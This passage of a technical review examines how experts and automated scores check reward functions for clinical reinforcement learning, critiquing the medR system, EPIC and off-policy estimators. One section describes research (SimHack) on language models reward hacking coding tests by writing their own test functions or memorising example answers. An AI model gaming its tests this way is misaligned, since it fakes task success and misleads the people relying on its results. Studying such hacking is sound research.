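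Participants averaged 65% by reading, but three of the 11 got all four pairs right. One of those three still called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". A person who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so three out of 11 is more than luck would normally produce, and some people can probably judge reward functions by reading them.

The printed list of pairs shows what the good readers could have noticed. Each reward is just four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. One pair was:

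- −1, −0.05, −0.25, 1
- −5, 1.5, 3.25, 5

Agents trained on the first reward kept the creature fed for about 37 of 200 steps, while agents trained on the second kept it fed for about 1. The second reward gives 1.5 points a step for "hungry only", so it has the same flaw as the earlier reward that kept the creature drinking forever.

In all 12 pairs, the better reward is the one with the lower number for "hungry only". A participant who compared only that number would have scored 100% without any coefficient. This rule is easy to spot in hindsight, and it comes partly from how the researchers picked the pairs, because they looked for rewards that grade states by how good they seem at the moment. Still, the fault was visible in a list of four numbers, and trained people missed it about a third of the time. They may have needed guidance on where to look, such as Knox and colleagues' sanity checks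 provide for driving.

The jump to 93% is less impressive than it looks because the coefficient compared each reward with a perfect expert. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger, and the researchers used the same score to decide which reward was right. A doctor who ranks patient stays will make some mistakes and disagree with other doctors about some pairs, so the coefficient will be a less reliable guide to which reward is right.

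We can use the 65% to estimate roughly how well a veto would work. When people choose between a good item and a bad one, the share of right choices equals the AUC, so these participants had an AUC of about 0.65 from reading alone. On the usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, a reviewer with that AUC who rejects 60% of flawed programs will also reject about 39% of sound ones. If 10 of 20 programs are flawed, about 4 flawed and 6 sound ones remain. The share of flawed programs falls from 50% to about 39%, a small improvement for several hours of reading. The hypothetical reviewer who wrongly rejected only 20% of sound programs reduced it to a third.

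That estimate could easily be wrong for clinicians. The participants weren't experts in the task and had to apply someone else's preferences, whereas clinicians would apply their own. On the other hand, medR's programs have units, thresholds and decay rates as well as weights, and nobody tells the reviewer that exactly one program in each pair is better.

### People who chose the numbers themselves

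Writing a reward differs from judging one, but the writer also has to decide when the reward is good enough. Booth and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could for the food-and-water task, choosing the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward themselves.

The participants could train an agent and see how it performed, which a reviewer of clinical code can't do, but 53% of them still settled on a reward whose best policy was clearly not what they wanted.

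Testing may have given the experts false confidence. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it does better than some alternative with the designer's own algorithm and settings but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They found that 68% of the experts overfit their reward. When an agent trains well, its designer can miss that the reward describes the wrong task, much as BCQ can make an excessive treatment penalty hard to notice. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

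A newer experiment is closer to a reviewer editing weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward is a sum of eight terms, and participants set the weight of each. All of them had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work.

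Participants read a description and simplified code for each term. They also watched 15 pairs of video clips, each marked with the landing that a domain expert preferred. The expert was one of the researchers, who had judged 148 pairs by eye. Whenever a participant changed a weight, the screen showed the new total reward for both landings in every pair, so participants could check whether the expert's choice scored higher. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

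The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and counted how often the spacecraft landed on the pad. The average success rate was 63% for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level on a one-sided test, but with so few people the estimate is imprecise.

The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is about as large as it can be for five scores between 0 and 100%. If the standard error measures the spread between participants, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never, even though all five were qualified and had readable terms, an expert's preferences and the totals already worked out for them. The participants changed the weights about 50 times on average before they were satisfied.

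This study is better evidence for the coefficient than the earlier one. The preferences came from a person watching videos, and success was measured separately, so the coefficient didn't already contain the answer. Muslimani and colleagues gave both groups the same comparisons. The coefficient only summed them up in one number, which seems to have made the weights much easier to tune.

A doctor who raises a penalty in medR's code from 0.1 to 0.3 sees neither the totals nor the coefficient, and makes the change only once. The Lunar Lander results suggest that such edits will often be wrong, even when the editor understands every term.

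### What watching reveals that reading doesn't

People who design rewards for robots normally judge them by watching the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods like *Eureka* on simulated robots. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots, first on whether the robot completed the task and then on whether it did so naturally.

Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. People agree more easily on whether something happened than on whether it happened in the right way. This may partly explain why doctors agreed so well about discharge summaries, where the main fact was whether the patient lived.

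The videos were a poor guide when they couldn't show the important quantity. On ordinary tasks with a robot arm, such as pressing a button, the ratings of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own score. On tasks in which a robot helps a disabled person, the correlation was 0.36. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons (roughly the weight of 300 kg), a force nobody can see in a video. A nurse who read the reward might have asked whether anything in it limited how hard the robot could press.

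Other faults are obvious on video but very hard to foresee from reading the reward. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote simple scripts that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Someone who read a reward for forward movement and an upright posture would be unlikely to think of either behaviour.

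Reviewers of clinical code may be well placed to notice that a reward omits a harm, but they have no way to see the unintended behavior it might produce, such as the medical equivalent of a robot rocking in place.

### Readers with no training in AI

Most of this evidence comes from specialists in reinforcement learning, and a clinician would usually know far less about the field. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested people without AI expertise and got a more hopeful result.

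Rani and colleagues compared rewards with *goals*, which list what should be true at the end. In one task, participants wrote a goal or a reward that would produce a given behaviour. In the other, they saw a goal or a reward together with a behaviour and decided whether that behaviour could be the best one under it. The researchers expected people to do better with goals. Participants strongly preferred goals but were about equally good at using both.

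That doesn't mean they were good at either. The tasks were also simple. Each action always had the same result, so readers never had to weigh a likely success against an unlikely disaster, which is where all nine driving rewards failed. Still, the result suggests that lack of training in AI is not the main obstacle, at least on small problems. The specialists' mistakes on the food-and-water task also suggest this, since they made them despite their training.

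The second job could be adapted for clinicians. A researcher could show a doctor the sepsis program and two courses of treatment for the same patient, one with vasopressors and one without, and ask which earns the higher return, rather than asking the doctor to predict the best policy from scratch. The researcher could work out the right answer by arithmetic, without a simulator. About 85 independent answers would usually be enough to tell a true success rate of 65% from guessing. A real study would need more, because answers from the same doctor or about the same program aren't fully independent. Twenty doctors answering ten questions each would be a reasonable start.

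## Automated offline scores and their blind spots

A computer can add up a program's rewards over thousands of recorded patient stays in seconds, which is the task human readers do worst. medR uses these totals to choose among its 20 candidate programs. Xu and colleagues run each program on the records of past patients, without training a policy, and check how the totals relate to three other facts about each stay. They reserve a tenth of the patients for choosing rewards and another tenth for testing them.

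### How medR scores a program

Each of the three scores is a correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises as the other falls.

*Survival fitness* compares a stay's total reward R with an outcome score G:

J_surv = ρ(R, G)

G = (1 if the patient survived, 0 if not) + (share of hours in which SOFA was less than 2 points from its value at admission)

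Xu and colleagues describe the second part as a check for increases in SOFA, or worsening organ failure. But the printed formula takes the absolute difference, so it also penalizes improvement. A surviving patient whose SOFA score falls from 10 to 4 after six hours and stays there for the rest of a 72-hour stay gets 1 for survival and 0.08 for stability. A survivor who stays at 10 throughout gets 2, and a patient who stays at 10 and then dies gets about 1. If medR uses the formula as printed, a program that rewards fast recovery will lose points.

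*Confidence fitness* uses U, the average number of hours since each reading was last measured:

J_conf = −ρ(R, U)

Because of the minus sign, a program scores well if it gives its highest totals to patients with recent measurements. Xu and colleagues want to avoid giving credit for decisions that doctors made on old information.

*Competence fitness* compares the total reward with a measure of efficiency, E:

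J_comp = ρ(R, E), where the efficiency of one hour is H(next hour) − H(this hour) − 0.1 × dose

H is a health score between 0 and 1. medR calculates it with a fixed formula instead of the candidate's own code. A reading that has a normal range scores 1 inside that range and less outside it. Other readings are labeled "lower is better" or "higher is better" and are scored on an S-shaped curve.

medR then has three numbers for each program and must pick one program. The table shows four invented candidates.

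| Candidate | Survival | Confidence | Competence | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | – |

B beats D on every score, so D drops out. No other program beats A, B or C on one score without losing on another, and programs like these make up the *Pareto front*. The *utopia point* is an imaginary program with the best value found for each score, here 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70. medR picks the program on the front closest to this point, which is B.

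This rule treats the three scores as equally important, so a program can offset a weaker link with survival by giving higher totals to patients with recent blood tests, a trade few doctors would accept.

### The reported scores

Xu and colleagues also scored versions of medR with one part removed. Each cell gives survival, confidence and competence, in that order.

| Version | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
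|---|---|---|---|
| Full medR | 0.68 / 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.66 / 0.60 |
| No feature selection | 0.61 / 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.42 |
| No potential function | 0.44 / 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.32 / 0.48 |
| No three-part design | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.70 / 0.58 |

The full version scores best in eight of the nine comparisons. Removing the potential function worsens the scores most, especially the confidence score for the ventilation task, which falls from 0.82 to 0.24.

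The paper's text puts survival fitness in dialysis at 0.40 without feature selection, but the table has 0.50. In a separate table of how often policies agree with doctors, two methods have the same dialysis results to two decimal places, including the spread, so one row is probably a copying error.

Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write a sepsis reward in one pass, from only a task description and a list of features. The reward scored 0.73 on survival, higher than medR's 0.68, but only 0.50 on competence. Both scores come from treatments that doctors gave, not from a policy, so the low competence score doesn't justify Xu and colleagues' interpretation that the policy would get its results through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. GPT-5 also had only one attempt, while medR's reward was chosen from 20, and it wasn't told about the competence criterion.

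A bigger problem is that medR uses the same three scores to select its rewards and to show that they are good. Xu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the scores depend on fixed records and play no part in training the policy. Testing on separate patients protects against a program that won by luck on one group. But if a score measures the wrong thing, the winner will do well on it in any group, and that result won't show that the reward is good.

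### A treatment penalty can look like good judgement

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. So if a program subtracts points for treatment, the patients who died will tend to have the lowest scores, whether or not the treatment helped them.

Suppose a program only subtracts 0.1 for each hour at the full dose of a vasopressor, and proportionally less for lower doses, regardless of the patient's condition. The table shows its results for four invented patients. Efficiency is the health change minus 0.1 for each full-dose hour, as in medR's competence score.

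| Patient | Full-dose hours | Outcome | Outcome without the drug | Health change | Total reward | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | Survived | Survives | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 4 | Survived | Dies | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Severe | 24 | Died | Dies | −0.2 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Critical | 40 | Died | Dies | −0.3 | −4.0 | −4.3 |

The total reward correlates with survival at 0.93 and with efficiency at 0.997. Yet the policy that maximizes total reward under this program never gives the drug. Under that policy, the moderate patient dies, but their total reward rises from −0.4 to 0.

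Any doctor would reject this program at a glance because it leaves out everything about the patient. The automated scores don't detect this omission. The correlation with efficiency is so high because health can change by at most 1 over a whole stay, while the dose part of efficiency keeps growing for as long as treatment lasts. For patients who need days of treatment, efficiency and the total reward are both mostly counts of doses.

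The confidence score would penalize this program, though for an unrelated reason. Staff measure sick patients more often, so the lowest totals coincide with the most recent readings. A program could offset that with a bonus for recent measurements, as the printed sepsis sample does.

Real candidates also reward health, so the penalty doesn't explain their whole scores, but it could explain part of each. There is a hint of this in the sepsis sample, whose treatment penalty can outweigh a full recovery. According to the sample's comments, that penalty came from the earlier candidate with the best competence score. Xu and colleagues could check how much the penalty contributes by scoring a program like the one above on their real patients. If that program got 0.5 on survival, medR's 0.68 would be much less impressive.

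The same confusion between severity and treatment also appears in a large set of real records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose among six drug strategies for preventing further clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The main reward was based on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069. When the reward also penalised early deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One grade of disability is worth about 0.17 in this reward, so even this gain was tiny, though it looked statistically reliable.

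Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how sick the patients were when they arrived. To test this, Rhee predicted each patient's outcomes from information that excluded treatment, then rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Rhee estimated that the correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but adjusting for that would raise the gain to only about 0.003.

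The original result had scored very well on a standard check for hidden confounding. That check looks for outside factors that affect both treatment choice and outcome, so it missed the bias here, which came from the reward itself. This evidence comes from one researcher's preprint using one registry, but the mechanism applies to medR too. Its survival score compares the raw outcomes of patients who arrived in very different conditions, without correcting for how likely each one was to survive.

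### Errors that the score shares with the code

The ventilation program treats lower carbon dioxide as always better. The competence score needs a label for every reading, and Xu and colleagues don't explain who or what assigned the labels. If carbon dioxide is labeled "lower is better", as in the code, the health score H gives 0.99 to the lowest reading on record, 0.97 to a normal 40 mmHg and 0.87 to 60 mmHg. These differences are smaller than in the program but go in the same wrong direction. A "normal range" label would have counted against the program when carbon dioxide fell too low.

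The SOFA score creates a similar problem. It is used in medR's candidate rewards, in the outcome score G and probably in H, and part of it rises with the dose of vasopressors. When staff reduce the dose, all three can therefore improve even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. A reward program's agreement with G or H is weak evidence that the program is sound if both the program and the score contain this error.

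### EPIC and the states missing from the records

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a more careful way to compare rewards without training. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, from 0 for rewards that always favour the same policies to 1 for complete opposites.

EPIC first removes any part of a reward that comes from a change in potential, since in a task without an end that part makes no difference to the best policy. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

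R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If R contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance measure on a simple maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards were close to the true reward (distances of 0.036 and 0.069 with samples from random movement), and policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies did badly. A rough version of the calculation for a similar task took 17 seconds.

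EPIC needs a reference reward to compare with, and medicine doesn't have one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without one, people could still group rewards built by different methods and put more trust in the larger groups. This wouldn't help much with 20 programs from one language model, since they may agree only because they share a mistake.

medR poses another obstacle because its rewards consist of a change in potential and a treatment cost. EPIC would remove the whole health score and compare only the costs, so a program that aims for a mean blood pressure of 75 and one that aims for 175 would have a distance of 0 if they penalised doses in the same way. That distance is correct for a stay that never ends, because the best policy under both programs would then be to give no treatment. For a useful comparison, someone would have to rewrite the programs so that the end of the stay earns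 its own reward.

medR's survival score has the reverse weakness, because it correlates totals without removing the potential, so a patient's starting health still affects the result. Gleave and colleagues prove that when starting states vary, adding a potential can push this kind of correlation almost anywhere. In one test with an agent on a line, two rewards that favour exactly the same policies had totals with a correlation of only about 0.37.

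The most worrying result for medicine involves a reward that Gleave and colleagues call *Mirage*. It is identical to the true reward in the maze except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. The distance EPIC finds depends on who produced the sample:

| Source of the sample | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| An expert who goes straight to the goal | 0.00005 |
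| Random movement | 0.017 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself. Nobody could have told the two rewards apart using the expert's data alone. Hospital records are much like the expert's data, because doctors try hard to keep patients out of the states where a bad reward might do damage. medR's correlations have the same limit, but a person reading the code doesn't, because a line that gives a huge reward for a rare state is as easy to read as any other.

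Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a policy can lose if it is trained on the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16 × K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K measures coverage. If a trained policy reaches some situation 100 times as often as it appears in the sample, K must be at least 100. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200 points, so the limit is informative only if it is below 200. For rewards of typical size 1, this requires a distance below 0.125 even with perfect coverage, which means a correlation above 0.97. When K is 100, the correlation must be above 0.999997. If the records don't contain a situation the policy reaches, there is no limit.

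*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) scores reward code for simulated robots using an example of expert behaviour instead of a reference reward. The score is the average of the share of recorded runs that get no more total reward than the expert's run, with some tolerance, and the share of randomly disturbed copies of the expert's run that get less than the original.

One expert run is enough for a robot, but intensive care has no obvious equivalent. A patient who recovered quickly with little treatment may have been less ill to begin with, so if that patient's stay were used, a program could score well by rewarding mild illness. The disturbed copies would also be a poor test of medR's programs, because the health total depends only on the start and end of the stay. Most of the noise in the readings would cancel out, and Sun and colleagues leave the last step undisturbed.

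### Estimating the value of a trained policy

Off-policy evaluation comes later in the process, when there is a policy to evaluate. Xu and colleagues use a common form called *weighted importance sampling*:

value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here R₁ is the first patient's total reward, and the weight w₁ is the probability that the new policy would choose all of that patient's treatments, divided by the probability that the doctors would. If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 0.01, the estimate is about as reliable as an average over 1.2 patients.

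In Rhee's stroke data, the effective number of patients was about 94 out of 44,894, although each patient had only two decision points and six possible treatments. medR's sepsis task has 25 possible treatments and up to 72 hourly decisions. Its policy chose the same treatment as the doctors in about 28% of the hours for patients who survived. If the hours were independent, the chance of the policy matching the doctors for a full 72-hour stay would be around 1 in 10⁴⁰. The estimate must therefore depend on softening the policy's choices or the weights in some way, but Xu and colleagues don't describe how or report an effective number of patients.

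They value every policy by the shared reward from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which played no part in training. Some of their results, with 95% intervals, are:

| Reward used for training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' treatment) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
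| Hand-designed hourly reward | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

Xu and colleagues describe medR's results as 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% better than the doctors'. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 60 to every sepsis total would leave the gap between medR and the doctors unchanged but turn the 77.3% into 766%.

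Comparing medR with other rewards is more useful. For ventilation, medR scores clearly higher than the hand-designed reward. For sepsis, it scores only slightly higher than a reward based only on SOFA, and the intervals overlap. For dialysis, it scores the same as a reward for survival alone.

All eight trained policies scored higher than the doctors on all three tasks, most of them by a wide margin, including those trained on rewards that Xu and colleagues consider poor. The policies may really be better, but more likely the measure favours something that trained policies have in common. Xu and colleagues don't print DeepSeek's reward, so readers can't check, for example, whether it penalises treatment. It may also reflect medical assumptions shared by the language models that wrote the other rewards.

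Other estimators avoid the extreme weights. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a model to predict the total future reward of each treatment if the new policy makes all later decisions. It uses every patient's data, but its predictions are less reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A *doubly robust* estimate combines these predictions with importance weights to reduce the variance. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) evaluates a sepsis policy with four estimators, which is sensible because they fail in different ways.

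An offline score can depend heavily on the choice of estimator. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that a learning algorithm's own prediction of its policy's value was 5 to 131 times the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also reports that three highly cited clinical papers claimed improvements without this second check.

None of these methods tests the reward. In the four-patient example, a perfect estimator would correctly show that never giving the drug is the best policy under the treatment penalty. *DeepEN* (2025), a system for feeding intensive-care patients, also checks whether patients with higher predicted returns die less often, and Xu and colleagues plot mortality against total reward for the same purpose. The treatment penalty would pass that check too, since the two patients who died have the lowest totals.

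### Predicting reward hacking before a training run

Recent work on language models tries to directly predict *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through a loophole without doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

Researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems from the website LeetCode, and deliberately left loopholes in the tests. In one set-up, the model could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. In the other, it could memorise the answers to the examples shown in the problem. They collected 325 training runs, which used about 9,000 GPU-hours.

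For each programming problem, SimHack tracks the probability that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, without simulating the language model. It learns from real training runs how a rewarded answer to one problem changes these probabilities for all the problems. It can then simulate a new training run many times on an ordinary processor to get a range of likely onsets of hacking.

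In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the results of eight new training recipes for the larger one. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and the number of answers per problem.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

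Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, perhaps because hacking never took over in the time available. Excluding that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still much lower than the error from the five real runs.

The predictions also helped delay hacking. Deng and colleagues designed several new orders for the problems and ran four that SimHack favoured. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. They also found that a model that hacks more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach that point sooner, so judging by early behaviour would have been misleading.

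SimHack makes its prediction before a training run, but it first needs other runs in the same environment. It also needs a detector that can tell a hack from a genuine answer, which is possible in SimHack's setting because the real tests are available. It compares ways of training on one flawed reward, whereas a medical team has to choose between rewards. Someone could try to adapt it to simulated patients, but they would first have to define what counts as a hack in a course of treatment. Even experienced doctors might disagree about whether a policy that gives slightly too little vasopressor is a hack.

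## How to combine expert review with automated scoring

Doctors and automated scores are good at catching different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Xu and colleagues don't describe any medR program that was both reviewed by doctors and scored automatically. The gain from adding a second check depends on which comes first, whether both miss the same flaws, and what the doctor is shown.

### Which filter comes first

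Suppose a language model writes 20 programs, half of them flawed, and a doctor needs 20 minutes to read each one. As in the earlier screening example, the doctor rejects 60% of the flawed programs and 20% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the offline score has a pass mark that rejects the same percentages.

The doctor needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read every program, but only 4 hours to read the 12 that are left if the computer applies the pass mark first. The order doesn't change which programs pass, because each one has to pass both filters. Computer time costs almost nothing, so the automated scoring should go first.

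With a ranking, the doctor can save even more time by starting with the top scorer, working down, and stopping at the first acceptable program. This leads to the same program as reading all 20 and choosing the highest scorer that passes. On average the doctor reads fewer than two programs, which takes about half an hour.

| Order | Expert time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 20, then score the survivors | 6 h 40 min | Slow |
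| Apply a pass mark, then review the rest | 4 h | Relies on a good pass mark |
| Rank by score, then review from the top | About 30 min | The doctor sees only the score's favourites |
| Review, amend and score again | At least 20 min more per amended program | Amendments can add new flaws |

A doctor who reads only one or two of the 20 programs won't notice that they all make the same mistake about carbon dioxide. A shared mistake like that would be a reason to change the prompt and start again. The doctor also knows that the program under review scored highest, and may be reluctant to reject it.

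### When both filters miss the same flaws

If each filter misses 40% of flawed programs and the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same programs, the figure is still 40%. In between, it depends on the correlation ρ between the misses:

share missed by both = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

The table applies this to the 20 programs. It assumes that the two filters wrongly reject sound programs independently, so 6.4 of the 10 sound ones pass both.

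| Filters | Flawed left | Sound left | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| Two, independent misses | 1.6 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 30% |
| Two, identical misses | 4.0 | 6.4 | 38% |

With identical misses, the second filter makes things worse, because it removes sound programs and no flawed ones.

Nobody has measured this correlation for doctors and offline scores. The flaws described so far suggest that it varies a lot by type of flaw. The entries below are judgements based on the earlier calculations.

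| Flaw | Doctor reading the code | medR's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lower carbon dioxide always scores better | Probably rejects it | May share the error |
| The reward only penalises drugs and ignores the patient | Rejects it at once | Can be very high |
| A long stay that ends in death beats a quick recovery | Could easily miss it | Low, since the totals don't track survival |
| SOFA improves when staff reduce a drug | medR's clinicians let it through | Share the error |
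| Treatment costs more than a full recovery is worth | Could easily miss it | May be higher because of it |

Two filters work well for catching a reward that ignores the patient or one that favours long stays ending in death. Both are likely to miss the SOFA error and the excessive treatment penalty, and a stricter pass mark wouldn't help, so those flaws need a different kind of check.

### Why the top scorer deserves suspicion

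A flaw that raises the score also raises the chance that its program wins. Suppose 10% of candidates have such a flaw, and that it adds one standard deviation to their score. If all the scores otherwise follow the same bell curve, the chance that the winner is flawed is:

| Number of candidates | Chance that the top scorer has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 200 | 59% |

Generating more candidates makes the problem worse. A flaw that *lowers* the score by the same amount would appear in the top-scoring candidate of 20 only about 1% of the time. The flaws that survive selection are therefore mostly ones that don't affect the score or that raise it.

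A doctor's approval only partly fixes this. If the doctor reads the highest-scoring of 20 candidates and accepts it, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 40% to about 25%, which is still higher than for one of the 20 picked at random without review. This comparison slightly undervalues the score, which may remove other flaws that a random pick would leave in.

One compromise is to use the score only to discard the worst programs. If the computer drops the bottom half and someone picks at random from the rest, the chosen program has about a 16% chance of having the flaw. This method loses some real information about which programs are best, so it makes sense only if people distrust the score at the top of its range.

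medR selects more than once, since its printed sepsis program combines parts of several top scorers. A part that raised the score for a bad reason could be carried over into the new program, even if nobody would have chosen the program it came from.

### Showing the doctor consequences as well as code

Much of what doctors miss in reward code is arithmetic that a short script could do for them. It could print each term's score for ordinary clinical values in the units doctors use, and plot the term over its full range. It could also calculate totals for invented patients, including a healthy person, a patient who dies early and one who needs drugs for days. It could show the doctor pairs of patient courses to rank, then compare the doctor's rankings with the reward code's.

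The following example shows how the carbon dioxide error would appear in medR's ventilation program. It uses the invented patient with metabolic acidosis from earlier, for whom a PaCO2 of about 26 mmHg is appropriate.

| What the doctor sees | How the error appears |
|---|---|
| Scores for clinical values | 16.9 mmHg scores 1.00 and a normal 40 scores 0.52 |
| A plot of the term | The curve falls all the way from the left edge, with no peak in the normal range |
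| An extreme patient | PaCO2 and pH together score 1.92 at 20 mmHg and 0.85 at 26 |
| The total for a stay | Ending a 24-hour stay at 20 instead of 26 adds about 0.09 |
| A pair of courses | With equal treatment costs, the program prefers 20 and the doctor prefers 26 |

The total also helps the doctor judge how much the error matters. If reaching 20 mmHg takes the next larger size of breath, the treatment penalty is about 0.056 an hour and cancels the gain of 0.09 in roughly two hours. The reward would then give a policy little incentive to ventilate the patient that hard all day. The program would also rank the two courses as the doctor does, but for the wrong reason, so a doctor who saw only that pair would miss the error.

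The sepsis program's excessive treatment penalty is the opposite case. Each term would look reasonable in a plot, but a patient who needs three days of vasopressors would have a far lower total than one who died early without treatment.

Ideally, the doctor would invent the test patients before reading the code. Someone who has just read a program about blood pressure and lactate will tend to think of patients who differ in those two measures, and may forget the harms that the program leaves out.

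Of these aids, only ranking has much evidence behind it. Muslimani and colleagues calculate a coefficient from ranked examples, and it helped practitioners choose between rewards on a toy task. Plots, score tables and invented patients are sensible and take little effort, but they still need testing with clinicians.

Trained policies can be tested with something close to the invented patients. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) change a patient's readings and check whether the policy responds as sepsis guidelines advise. They report in their abstract for a November 2026 conference that one sepsis policy wrongly lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. They attribute such errors to policies copying harmful patterns in the records, such as doctors withdrawing treatment from patients in end-of-life care.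 Even a perfect reward review wouldn't find that error, because it comes from the data. A second policy, trained with extra safeguards, passed their audit.

### EARS: preferences between imagined courses

In another approach, the expert chooses between outcomes and a computer works out the weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a version called EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which is interesting for medicine because it builds a reward without a simulator or past records.

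EARS begins with a conversation between two copies of a language model, Gemini 3. One plays a *stakeholder* with opinions about the task, and the other plays a *facilitator*. They follow a fixed series of prompts to list what people might care about, drop anything the available data can't measure, and write a short Python function for each remaining item. These functions are the reward's *features*. For a policy on covid lockdowns, they might measure the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules.

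The model also estimates the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over an episode. If strictness runs from 0 to 1 and an episode has 192 steps, the total for strictness runs from 0 to 192. EARS makes an *imagined trajectory* by picking a random total for each feature within its range. These totals don't come from an actual sequence of events, and some combinations may be physically impossible.

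EARS then asks which of two imagined trajectories is better. The two differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. An invented pair for sepsis might be:

- 10 hours in shock and 20 vasopressor units
- 4 hours in shock and 60 vasopressor units

where one unit is one dose level for one hour. A doctor who prefers the course with 4 hours in shock is saying that avoiding 6 hours of shock is worth 40 extra units. An hour of shock must therefore cost at least 6.7 times as much as a unit of the drug. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, and EARS picks the next question where the remaining possibilities disagree most.

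The final reward adds up the features, each multiplied by its weight. If the answers are free of error, EARS looks for weights that agree with all of them. If the answers may contain mistakes, it assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference between their total rewards, R₁ and R₂:

P(prefer trajectory 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

so a difference of 2.2 means a 90% chance of choosing the better one. EARS then finds the weights that make the recorded answers most likely.

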